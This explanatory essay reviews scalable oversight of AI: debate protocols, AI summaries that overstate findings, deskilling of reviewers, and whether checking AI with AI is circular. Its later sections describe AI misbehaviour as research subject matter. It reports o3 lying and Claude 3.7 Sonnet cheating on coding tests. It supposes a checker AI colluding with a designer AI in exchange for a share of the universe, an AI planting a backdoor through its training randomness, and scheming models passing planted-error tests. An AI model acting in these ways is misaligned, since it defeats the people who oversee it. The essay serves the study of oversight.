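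If a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two large primes, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says the number is prime and splits this into two claims: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably identifying a false one would amount to factoring the number, and nobody has published a fast method for that. In the debate about the primes up to 16, Bob could always tell which half was wrong. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he can do the same on every question.

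The honest debater can only say there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge can't easily tell the two cases apart. If she checks ten random steps of a 1,000-step argument that has one fatal error, she has a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with that power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, that means questions in MA, roughly a version of NP in which the judge can make random checks. This limit removes most of debate's theoretical advantage over a single adviser.

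Their rules do help with another kind of error, which Bowkis and colleagues worry about in safety assessments, where every finding is correct but several rest on the same assumption. A debater can accept all the findings and dispute the step from them to the conclusion. This helps the judge only if the debater has noticed the shared assumption and can name it, because a mere suspicion that the conclusion is wrong gives her nothing to check.

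### Betting on where the flaw is

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power, but its debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. To keep the debate short, Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that nobody has to locate the flaw.

Alice, now called the *prover*, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks one whose probability she thinks he has set too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until a human judges the claim that remains. She gains points when she is right about the direction of his error and loses points when she is wrong.

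Suppose that exactly one of the ten claims in Alice's argument is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, but no chance that all ten are. If Alice bets that one of the claims deserves more than 90%, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

The new theorem has two conditions for an honest prover to win. She must know the answer to every smaller claim, and her argument must be *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that these errors overturn the conclusion is at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it is stable with ρ = 4. But if a conclusion needs 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% chance of error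 in each can be enough to overturn it. Bob can defeat such an argument even if it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their rules provide no way to distinguish it from an unsound argument of the same form.

If the conditions hold, and the argument splits into smaller claims d times, an honest prover scores at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. Any prover's average score is at most

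(share of questions answered correctly) × 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ + a small error

so she can earn the full amount only by being right almost every time. The upper limit holds even for unstable arguments, which means that the conditions protect the method's usefulness, not its safety. But the scores can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest prover's guarantee is 1/256 of a point, and Bob needs more computing power to keep his own errors below a smaller figure.

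A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem. Because the result is a proof, it does not show whether real models would learn to play this way, or how many of the arguments that matter for safety are stable.

### What the judge knows at the end

The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* expresses the ambitious hope that, with debate, whenever people rely on an AI's answer, it rests on something a human fully understood. Debate can succeed without achieving that. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to whether a statement about "free functors" follows from three others that they both accept. The judge can see that it follows without knowing what a functor is. Her verdict may be well founded, but she couldn't explain the theorem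 and would fail a comprehension audit on it.

In the code review example, if the AI that wrote the change loses the debate, the judge knows of one specific flaw in the change. If it wins, she knows that the opponent's best objection failed. Her approval of the rest of the change depends on whether the opponent could find any serious flaw and had good reason to point it out.

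## Do summaries and assistants weaken reviewers' own understanding?

A debater gains by telling the judge what the other side left out, but a reviewer who reads a summary usually has nobody to point out what it omits. Suppose a lab runs 400 trials to test whether its model sabotages code. In the full report, the researchers write that the model sabotaged nothing in two simulated codebases, that they dropped 30 trials that crashed, and that the result may not hold elsewhere. An AI condenses this to "The model does not sabotage code." The AI has treated the method as unimportant and dropped the doubt about other settings. The reviewer can't ask why 30 trials crashed, because she doesn't know that any did.

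Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that shortening a text helps the reader until it removes the conditions under which a finding holds. A summary without those conditions makes a different claim from the original. How much can be cut depends on what the reader wants to do. The sentence about sabotage may be enough to decide whether to open the report, but not whether to release the model. They worry most that people will save a summary written for the first purpose and later use it for the second. They present this as a prediction, since nobody has yet tracked an AI summary from one use to the next.

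### Findings that come out stronger

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The study looked for summaries that dropped a quantity (turning a result about some patients into one about patients in general), changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Three of the models broadened conclusions in 26–73% of cases. For clinical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in AI summaries than in experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. The Claude models did best, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts.

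Changing "lowered" to "lowers" counts as a generalisation by this measure, even if the broader claim is true, so these figures are not rates of false statements.

Newer models have a similar tendency. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from research findings and radiology reports. One radiologist had listed lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a scan, and a model stated it as the explanation. On average, the models changed how certain a sentence sounded 30% to 49% of the time, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase the certainty as to reduce it. Better prompts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Several of the models were small, and an AI judge did the scoring. People are also a weak standard for comparison, since they often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain, and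 journalists inflate scientific findings too.

The distortion can grow when one AI rewrites another's text. One Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found a text more credible after it had passed repeatedly from AI to AI, even if the original was full of caveats. A lab where agents summarise other agents' summaries could therefore get reports that sound more certain than the experiments justify.

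*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters who didn't know who had written each summary preferred the human one to any given model's in 66–90% of comparisons. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but those by GPT and Claude more coherent. This is awkward for a reviewer, who can judge coherence from the summary alone but needs the original to judge informativeness and faithfulness.

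AI summarises some kinds of text better than others. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4 summarised simulated patient records about as accurately as clinicians did and was less likely to omit important information. But in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found 45% of the summaries not thorough enough.

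### Links back to the source

Spitale and Germani concede that critics often compare AI summaries with the wrong alternative. A busy reader may otherwise read nothing, and even a summary that overstates a finding can be better than that. A summary is more useful if it shows where to look in the original.

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) asked 20 people questions about medical notes that came with summaries. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the software highlighted the matching passage in the note. On questions about points the summary had got wrong, people answered correctly 12.5% of the time without these links and 70% of the time with them. Readers could also highlight every passage the summary drew on, so the unhighlighted text showed what it had left out. However, a typical note was only about 300 words long, and the questions directed people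 to the errors.

Without such questions, people may not check the sources. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) gave eight physicians AI summaries of long patient records, with references to the original notes. The physicians answered 69.5% of questions from the summary alone. They were about as accurate as when they had only the records, and they weren't significantly faster, although seven of the eight said the summaries would save them time.

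Links can also create false confidence, because a reviewer who sees a link but doesn't open it has no more evidence than before. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. In the leading companies' models, the links nearly always worked and usually led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported only 39–77% of the claims. More research made this worse. As the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. The true shares may be higher, because the test assumed a citation also covered any uncited sentences before it in the same passage.

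### Learning with and without AI

Even a reviewer who opens the source needs enough skill to judge it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people still acquire that skill when AI helps them work. It gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half the developers, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

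The AI group scored 50% on average. The paper reports that this was 17% lower than the group without AI, but the reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, but four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs when an assistant misses something. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug.

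Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
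| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the stronger developers may simply have asked better questions. Still, the lowest scores came from people who had AI check their work, the use closest to AI-assisted evaluation. They consulted the chatbot often, but to solve problems rather than understand them. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the differences last.

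In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, showed them each change to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to put the code together themselves. Students with the agent built better games but did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what they were for. Reading the changes and summaries hadn't made up for not writing the code. Those who accepted edits automatically or pasted in the instructions tended to understand less. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, students who had used it did little better than the others, despite starting from better code.

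With the agent, students with weak coding backgrounds built games as good as those of stronger students, but understood their games less well. An employer who looks only at finished work would therefore struggle to tell which students could oversee the agent.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

These experiments took at most a few hours. To find out what happens to experts over months, researchers have studied doctors who use AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% of the 648 after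 it.

If AI caused this drop, a few months of use lowered experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, and a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the difference.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, while and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

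| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI, but they didn't clearly learn anything from it. The unadjusted results for all 13 doctors make a fall of more than about four percentage points unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with the six-point fall in Poland. A smaller fall could have gone unnoticed, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

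### Ironies and illusions

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation might undermine the people who supervise it. Designers automate a task and keep an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets out of practice because they rarely do the task, yet they must handle the cases the machine can't. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. She also pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned by running them by hand, experience that later generations would lack.

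As Lin and colleagues noted, this kind of loss is hard to notice while the assistant is working. Suppose an assistant catches 90% of serious flaws and a reviewer catches 40% of the rest, so together they catch 94%. If years of relying on the assistant reduce the reviewer's rate to 10%, they still catch 91%. But the proportion of serious flaws they miss rises by half, from 6% to 9%, and for any type of flaw that the assistant always misses, the detection rate falls from 40% to 10%.

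Bainbridge's point about later generations has better support than the idea that experts lose skills they already have. In two experiments, people learned or understood less when AI did the work, while the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether experts lose skills. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that with AI they review less code, learn fewer new languages and more often lose track of what their code should do, but they reported no real change in how much they find and fix bugs. Experts can also stop using a skill without having lost it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

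In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI could give scientists *illusions of understanding*. Scientists might think they understand something more deeply than they do, or believe they have considered every hypothesis when they have considered only those AI tools can test. They might also treat AI as free of any point of view.

The coding experiments provide some evidence against the first illusion. Students who used the agent reported understanding their code less well, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users reported learning less, so both groups seem to have had some idea of what they were missing. The students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. People seem to be worse at noticing that an AI's answer is wrong. Recchia's freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, and most of the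 physicians who sent patients erroneous AI drafts considered the drafts safe. Tufano's developers looked mainly at the lines GPT-4 had flagged, which resembles the second illusion, but nobody asked them whether they thought they had covered everything.

### Calculators and teachers

A developer interviewed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) compared AI to the calculator, another tool to which people have handed over a skill. The comparison works for skills such as remembering a programming language's syntax, but calculators are so reliable that hardly anyone needs to check them. A reviewer who relies on an assistant to find flaws may lose the skill needed to notice its mistakes, before anyone has shown that the assistant is reliable enough to go unchecked.

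People can also learn from assistants. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Over a third described work previously beyond their reach, and developers reported learning new skills. However, these are self-reports, and being able to do work with AI doesn't mean being able to check it. Many developers in the 2024 study also said they learned faster with AI but worried about gaps in their knowledge.

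*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate work but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower, and that these effects depend heavily on how people use it. The paper also cautions that no one has shown that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Companies' usage data show how people use the skills they have, but not whether they are gaining new ones.

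Practice at judging probably helps too. The fact-checkers Jain and colleagues studied improved until the assistant's evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate. A team could therefore have junior reviewers examine some changes before seeing the assistant's comments, and test their comprehension without the assistant to see whether they are learning.

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, learning used up much of the time that AI saved. The groups that learned most took 22 to 24 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who had the chatbot write everything and about 25 for people without AI. Anthropic expects AI to save more time on repetitive or familiar tasks. Senior engineers have little left to learn from these tasks, but juniors often learn the job by doing them, so a team that gives all such work to AI will need another way to train its future reviewers.

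## Is it circular to check AI with AI?

The less reviewers understand the work themselves, the more their verdicts depend on the assistant. A team could have another AI check the assistant, but critics think this goes round in a circle. Their objection has four steps:

1. People need help evaluating an AI's work because they can't tell whether it is sound.
2. The assistant is an AI of the same kind, and its evaluation is more AI work.
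3. So people can't tell whether the assistant's evaluation is sound.
4. A further assistant that checks the first one produces yet another evaluation, and people can't tell whether that one is sound either.

These steps combine three complaints that need different answers. The first is a *regress*, in which every checker needs another checker, so the checking never ends. The second is *shared untrustworthiness*, because whatever makes the AI being checked unreliable, such as a gap in its training or a hidden goal, probably affects the assistant too. The third is a *hidden limit*. A reviewer working alone usually knows when she has reached something she can't judge. With an assistant, she still depends on something she can't judge, but she may not notice it because it is inside the assistant's evaluation.

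The regress is the easiest of the three complaints to answer. Companies don't need an endless line of auditors, because checking can stop wherever someone can confirm a result directly. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, wants AI-assisted evaluation to stop there too. People would judge each of the assistants' small tasks separately, then use the assistants to judge larger tasks, so all the evaluation would ultimately depend on human judgements. This doesn't answer the other two complaints, because a single bad assistant is enough to raise them.

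### A gauge that checks itself

Philosophers have long discussed whether a source of information can be used to show its own reliability. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston asked how anyone could show that the senses are reliable, given that people have to use their senses to compile the track record. He called an argument *epistemically circular* if accepting its premises already means relying on the source it is supposed to prove reliable. Such an argument isn't logically circular, since its conclusion isn't one of its premises, but it works equally well for bad sources. For example, a fortune-teller could use a crystal ball to confirm that the ball's earlier visions were correct.

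Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) describes Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Whenever she looks at it, she notes the reading and then uses that reading to note how much fuel is in the tank. The two always match, so she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Stewart Cohen's *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) raises the same problem for colour vision. Most philosophers agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, though they disagree about where she went wrong.

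A team can make Roxanne's mistake with an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant reviews 1,000 code changes, and the team measures its accuracy by having it recheck each of its own verdicts. The team also plants 50 serious bugs and counts how many the assistant finds. The table compares a good assistant with one that is poor but consistent.

| | Assistant that catches 90% of serious bugs | Assistant that catches 10% |
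|---|---|---|
| Share of its own verdicts it confirms | 99% | 99% |
| Planted bugs it finds, out of 50 | About 45 | About 5 |

The team would see 99% in either case, so that figure gives it no reason to think it has the good assistant. The planted bugs do give it evidence, because the team knows, without asking the assistant, where it put them.

An assistant's agreement with itself can still be useful once someone has checked it against the truth. Jain and colleagues did this by comparing their fact-checker's confidence with labels from trained raters.

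Scientists have used planted answers to test instruments too. In 1981, the philosopher Ian Hacking described such a test for microscopes. Technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until the letters are invisible to the naked eye, and make a metal copy at that size. If the microscope shows the same letters, people have good reason to trust what it shows at that scale, because they drew the letters themselves. Leike proposed a similar test for AI assistants in 2022. Researchers deliberately make some of a model's answers better or worse, then measure how quickly and accurately people can tell the difference with various kinds of help.

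Testing with planted errors avoids the circularity, but only for the kinds of error that someone has planted. Even for those, finding 45 of 50 planted bugs is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%. An AI might also recognise that it is being tested, which a microscope can't do. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay last updated in 2025 and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI that understands its situation can choose what people see it do, so they can't use its behaviour to establish anything it wants to hide from them. A good score on planted errors is therefore strong evidence about an assistant that makes honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence about one that might be trying to pass the test.

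### Is evaluation easier than generation?

The objection assumes that people who need AI to do the work can't judge the work either. Leike disagrees, arguing that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. A football fan can see who is winning without being able to play, a shopper can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and a company can assess its employees in much less time than they spend working. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike extended the claim to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

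The 2022 essay's most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that once had two committees independently review the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. The two committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

Chance could account for much of the 77% agreement. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked that share at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, each committee rejects nearly half of the papers that the other accepts. The reviewers can clearly detect some differences in quality, but a lab couldn't rely on a safety verdict that a second panel had almost even odds of reversing. Two committees can also agree because they overlook the same flaw.

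Leike also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether an encrypted file contains one. Work designed to deceive is especially hard to evaluate. For example, a malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would find nothing wrong with the code. If she also couldn't run the code safely before approving it, writing her own version might be easier than finding the flaw.

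Computer science has a stark version of the same problem. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no general method can determine whether any program will stop. Writing is easier because the author can choose to keep the program simple, while a reviewer must assess any program submitted.

However, the reviewer can refuse work she can't follow, and Leike's plan relies on this. Suppose an AI writes code that works only if a certain large number is prime, and offers no evidence that it is. The assistant points out that the evidence is missing, and the team rejects the code without needing to know whether the AI had a correct hunch or was planting a bug. Under this rule, people only have to recognise which work they can judge, even if they can't judge everything an AI might produce.

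The rule wastes good work, so a lab in a race may not want to follow it. It also fails when a reviewer wrongly believes she understands something. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this happens all the time. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth predicts that careful research on almost any object in the house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator, would reveal a serious defect that the buyer hadn't thought to look for. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice.

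Wentworth believes this explains most of the disagreement with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. If checking is generally easy, as Wentworth takes Christiano to believe, delegation works, and so does having AIs delegate smaller pieces to other AIs. But if people routinely miss what matters, each extra layer of delegation repeats the problem.

One reader replied that shoppers don't need the best possible refrigerator, only one that improves their lives, and that they gain enormously from not having to build their own. This is a good argument for delegating most work, but it is less reassuring for a safety assessment, where a single defect that nobody thought to look for could make the system unsafe.

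### Complaints that can be confirmed

The third step of the objection is wrong about critiques that point to a specific flaw, because people can often tell whether that part of an assistant's evaluation is sound even when they couldn't have produced it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that judging whether a reported bug is real is easier than finding it. The reviewer can confirm the bug even if the assistant is the same model that wrote the code, or has bad intentions, just as a driver can check a stranger's claim that her headlights are on without knowing whether he is honest.

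The same reasoning doesn't apply when the assistant reports no flaws. A stranger's silence gives the driver no reason to think her lights are off unless she knows he would have noticed and told her. A malicious assistant would soon get caught inventing bugs but might never get caught hiding real ones. Checking its complaints therefore protects reviewers mainly from invented bugs, the kind of dishonesty a capable assistant has least reason to choose. It also doesn't show what share of real flaws the assistant finds, which the team needs to know before concluding anything from its silence.

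### Setting AIs against each other

Debate gives an AI a reason to point out flaws in another AI's work. If it gains whenever it exposes a flaw, its silence is some evidence that the work is sound, even to a judge who trusts neither system. Courts and markets also get useful information from people with selfish motives. A commenter on Wentworth's essay *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) pointed out that small countries do better when several great powers compete for their support, and that voters do better when politicians face rivals. The commenter added that setting two AIs against each other needn't mean running more AI, because a lab can replace two copies of one system with one copy each of two systems, and use its power to reward either of them as leverage.

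Yudkowsky expects the arrangement to break down with sufficiently intelligent systems. Suppose one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it does better by approving the design than by reporting it. Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences couldn't make this deal, so the argument doesn't apply to debates between systems at roughly that level. Those systems might still find simpler ways to cooperate, particularly if they are copies of the same model.

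Rivalry also doesn't help two AIs find a flaw that neither can detect, though it can make up for dishonesty they share.

### Weaker assistants and narrower ones

The objection's second step, that the assistant is the same kind of AI as the system it checks, needn't be true. Leike's essay lists ways to make an AI that does research safer than a general-purpose agent. It could work without an internet connection, long-term memory or goals of its own, and developers could deliberately damage its knowledge of subjects it doesn't need. A still narrower assistant could search for mathematical proofs, and an ordinary program could check each one. It wouldn't matter how the assistant found a proof, so people would only need to trust the simple checker and be sure they had stated the right theorem.

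A weaker assistant may also be too limited to deceive anyone, and people can test it on problems they fully understand. This is a good answer to the objection that neither AI can be trusted, if the two have different weaknesses. But a system much stronger than the assistant can produce flaws that the assistant can't see. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* found that oversight succeeded less often as this gap in ability grew. A lab can close the gap by using a stronger assistant, but then it has to explain why people should trust that one.

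The title of *Godzilla Strategies* comes from a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who said that using software to correct hardware errors is like asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Several readers objected that engineers routinely correct hardware errors with software. Storage systems keep extra copies of data and use mathematical codes to repair corrupted files, which makes the system far more reliable than any one disk.

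Someone in the same discussion replied that these codes rest on a precise theory of which errors they can catch. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. The codes also work best when failures are random and mostly independent. The readers' examples do show that unreliable parts can make a reliable whole, but a lab still has to show that its AI systems fail independently, and it can only do that by measuring.

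Wentworth's main worry is that a lab that uses AI to find problems it couldn't find itself has no other way to notice when the AI misses one, whereas a company that loses a disk knows about it and replaces it. Wentworth accepts that AI overseers could be part of a workable plan, but thinks the hard part would have to be solved by something else, such as tools that let people see what is going on inside the systems.

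### A chain of trusted generations

Leike proposes crossing the growing gap in ability in small steps. People check one generation of AI thoroughly and use it to help check a slightly stronger one, which then helps with the next. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) discusses OpenAI's version of the plan, in which a new team would try to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team would first work out how to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but Bowkis and colleagues describe a current version of the idea. Developers first confirm that a set of research agents isn't *scheming*, or secretly working towards goals of its own. The agents then help build the safety case for each later generation.

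The plan is appealing because people don't have to get from today's AI to superintelligence in a single leap of trust. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike argues that developers can adjust their safeguards model by model. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues for starting now, because today's models are fairly capable and well aligned, so people can use them to monitor the next generation. The record so far is mixed. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* lists worrying behaviour in some of the first models to receive heavy reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests. People noticed these problems, which supports the plan, but they couldn't respond to any they missed.

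AI has already begun doing some of the work in such a chain. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception. The agents' methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. One of the tests was Petri, an AI-run audit of the model's behaviour, so some of the evidence that AI had improved the model's alignment came from AI.

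Small doubts add up over many generations of AI. Suppose a lab is 95% confident that each new generation is sound. If the risks are independent, the chance that ten generations in a row are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, though other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumption about each link | Chance that all ten are sound |
|---|---|
| 95% confidence, independent risks | 60% |
| 95% confidence, but one shared cause would make every link fail | 95% |
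| 99.5% confidence, independent risks | 95% |
| 95% confidence, and outside tests reveal half of the failures in time to fix them | 78% |
| Two independent checks, each of which fails 5% of the time | 98% |
| Two such checks, with a shared weakness behind 2 of the 5 percentage points | 81% |

A lab that wants to be 95% sure of the tenth generation needs about 99.5% confidence in each link, unless it has several checks that fail independently. The shared cause in the second row produces a high figure, but it would also prevent any later generation from discovering the problem, because all of them would have it.

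The table also treats the links as equally hard, but later ones would involve more capable systems that people understand less well, so confidence would probably fall along the chain. The 95% also needs evidence to support it. If a lab is confident in the fifth generation only because the fourth approved it, and in the fourth only because the third did, and so on, then its confidence in all of them depends on how well people examined the first. Adding a link gives the lab no new evidence unless someone also tests that link from outside the chain.

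*OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) compares the plan to a game of telephone, in which the message changes a little with each player. In the discussion of *Godzilla Strategies*, a defender of the plan imagined an ordinary Tokyo policeman who helps train a slightly more powerful policeman, and so on. The last trustworthy one might warn that the next would be a Godzilla. A critic replied that a plan with a hundred such steps could go wrong at any of them. The defender then suggested linking many chains together so that no single bad policeman could ruin the plan. The last two rows of the table show that this would help a great deal if the chains failed for different reasons, but much less if they shared a weakness.

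### Judging the work and judging its maker

People often trust work they haven't checked because they know something about how it was produced. Most readers of a string theory textbook can't verify it, but they know physics professors wrote it. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. As outputs become harder to judge directly, evaluation depends more on what people know about the process.

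Leike argues that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, even a human who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else. But Carlsmith's distinction suggests that people who can evaluate a human's research might not be able to evaluate the same research from an AI. Colleagues usually have good evidence that a human researcher is honestly trying to do good work, and they rely on it when they read the results. They may have no such evidence about an AI, so they would have to judge its work more strictly on its merits.

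Researchers can get evidence about the process by examining an AI's inner workings, or by studying how it behaves on tasks where they can check its work and then trying to work out whether it will behave the same way where they can't. Microscope users make the same kind of inference when they test an instrument on a known grid before using it on unknown cells. For AI, the inference is least secure if the system is scheming, because it could behave well only where people can check. Carlsmith concludes that labs would then have to evaluate the outputs well enough to make up for the missing evidence about the process, and that using schemers at all should be a temporary last resort.

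Carlsmith thinks labs can avoid the circle by automating research in the right order. Much alignment research is like ordinary science, where experiments can show whether a claim is wrong and people have a good record of evaluating the work. Other alignment research is *conceptual*, like philosophy or overall safety strategies. People can only think and argue about it, and they often never agree. Labs could automate the experimental research first, use large amounts of it to test methods such as debate and to study how AI systems behave, and then rely on the improved methods when they automate the conceptual research.

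This works only if people can build the first trustworthy AI researcher without much AI help on conceptual questions. If they needed that help, Carlsmith notes, then "on pain of circularity" it would have to come from something other than the researcher they were trying to build. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first step requires mostly experimental research, but accepts that someone must still combine the results into an accurate judgement of the risk, which is partly a conceptual task. Bowkis and colleagues consider that judgement hard to supervise even when every experiment behind it is sound. The circularity objection is therefore strongest when a lab decides that its first AI researcher is safe to rely on.

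Carlsmith's first AI researcher only has to match the best human experts, so people can get started without evaluating work far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky's objections mostly concern the later stages. *AGI Ruin* argues that people could foresee every effect of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than humans in that field, so people couldn't check any plan powerful enough to protect the world. Carlsmith could accept this about superintelligence and still hope that trusted AI researchers would have taken over the checking by then. Yudkowsky would reply that people can't establish that those researchers deserve their trust.

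### The client who can't tell

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink. The expert can't get the client to see that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to AI will be in the client's position. They won't know what to ask for or be able to tell a real expert from a confident fraud.

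For example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan, and the model just continues the text in a plausible way. A colleague inspects the model's inner workings and correctly reports that it isn't thinking about deceiving anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody asks whether the answer has anything to do with the plan's actual results. The report is true, but people draw the wrong conclusion from it because they don't understand that it leaves this question open. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one.

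This is the most serious form of the complaint about the hidden limit, because it applies even to an honest assistant. Labs usually improve their methods by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but they can't fix a failure they don't recognise. Even a visible failure may be hard to learn from. One example in the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 essay is a product that works only if all 100 people who built it did their jobs correctly. If it fails, the person who made one small part may never find out whether that part was to blame.

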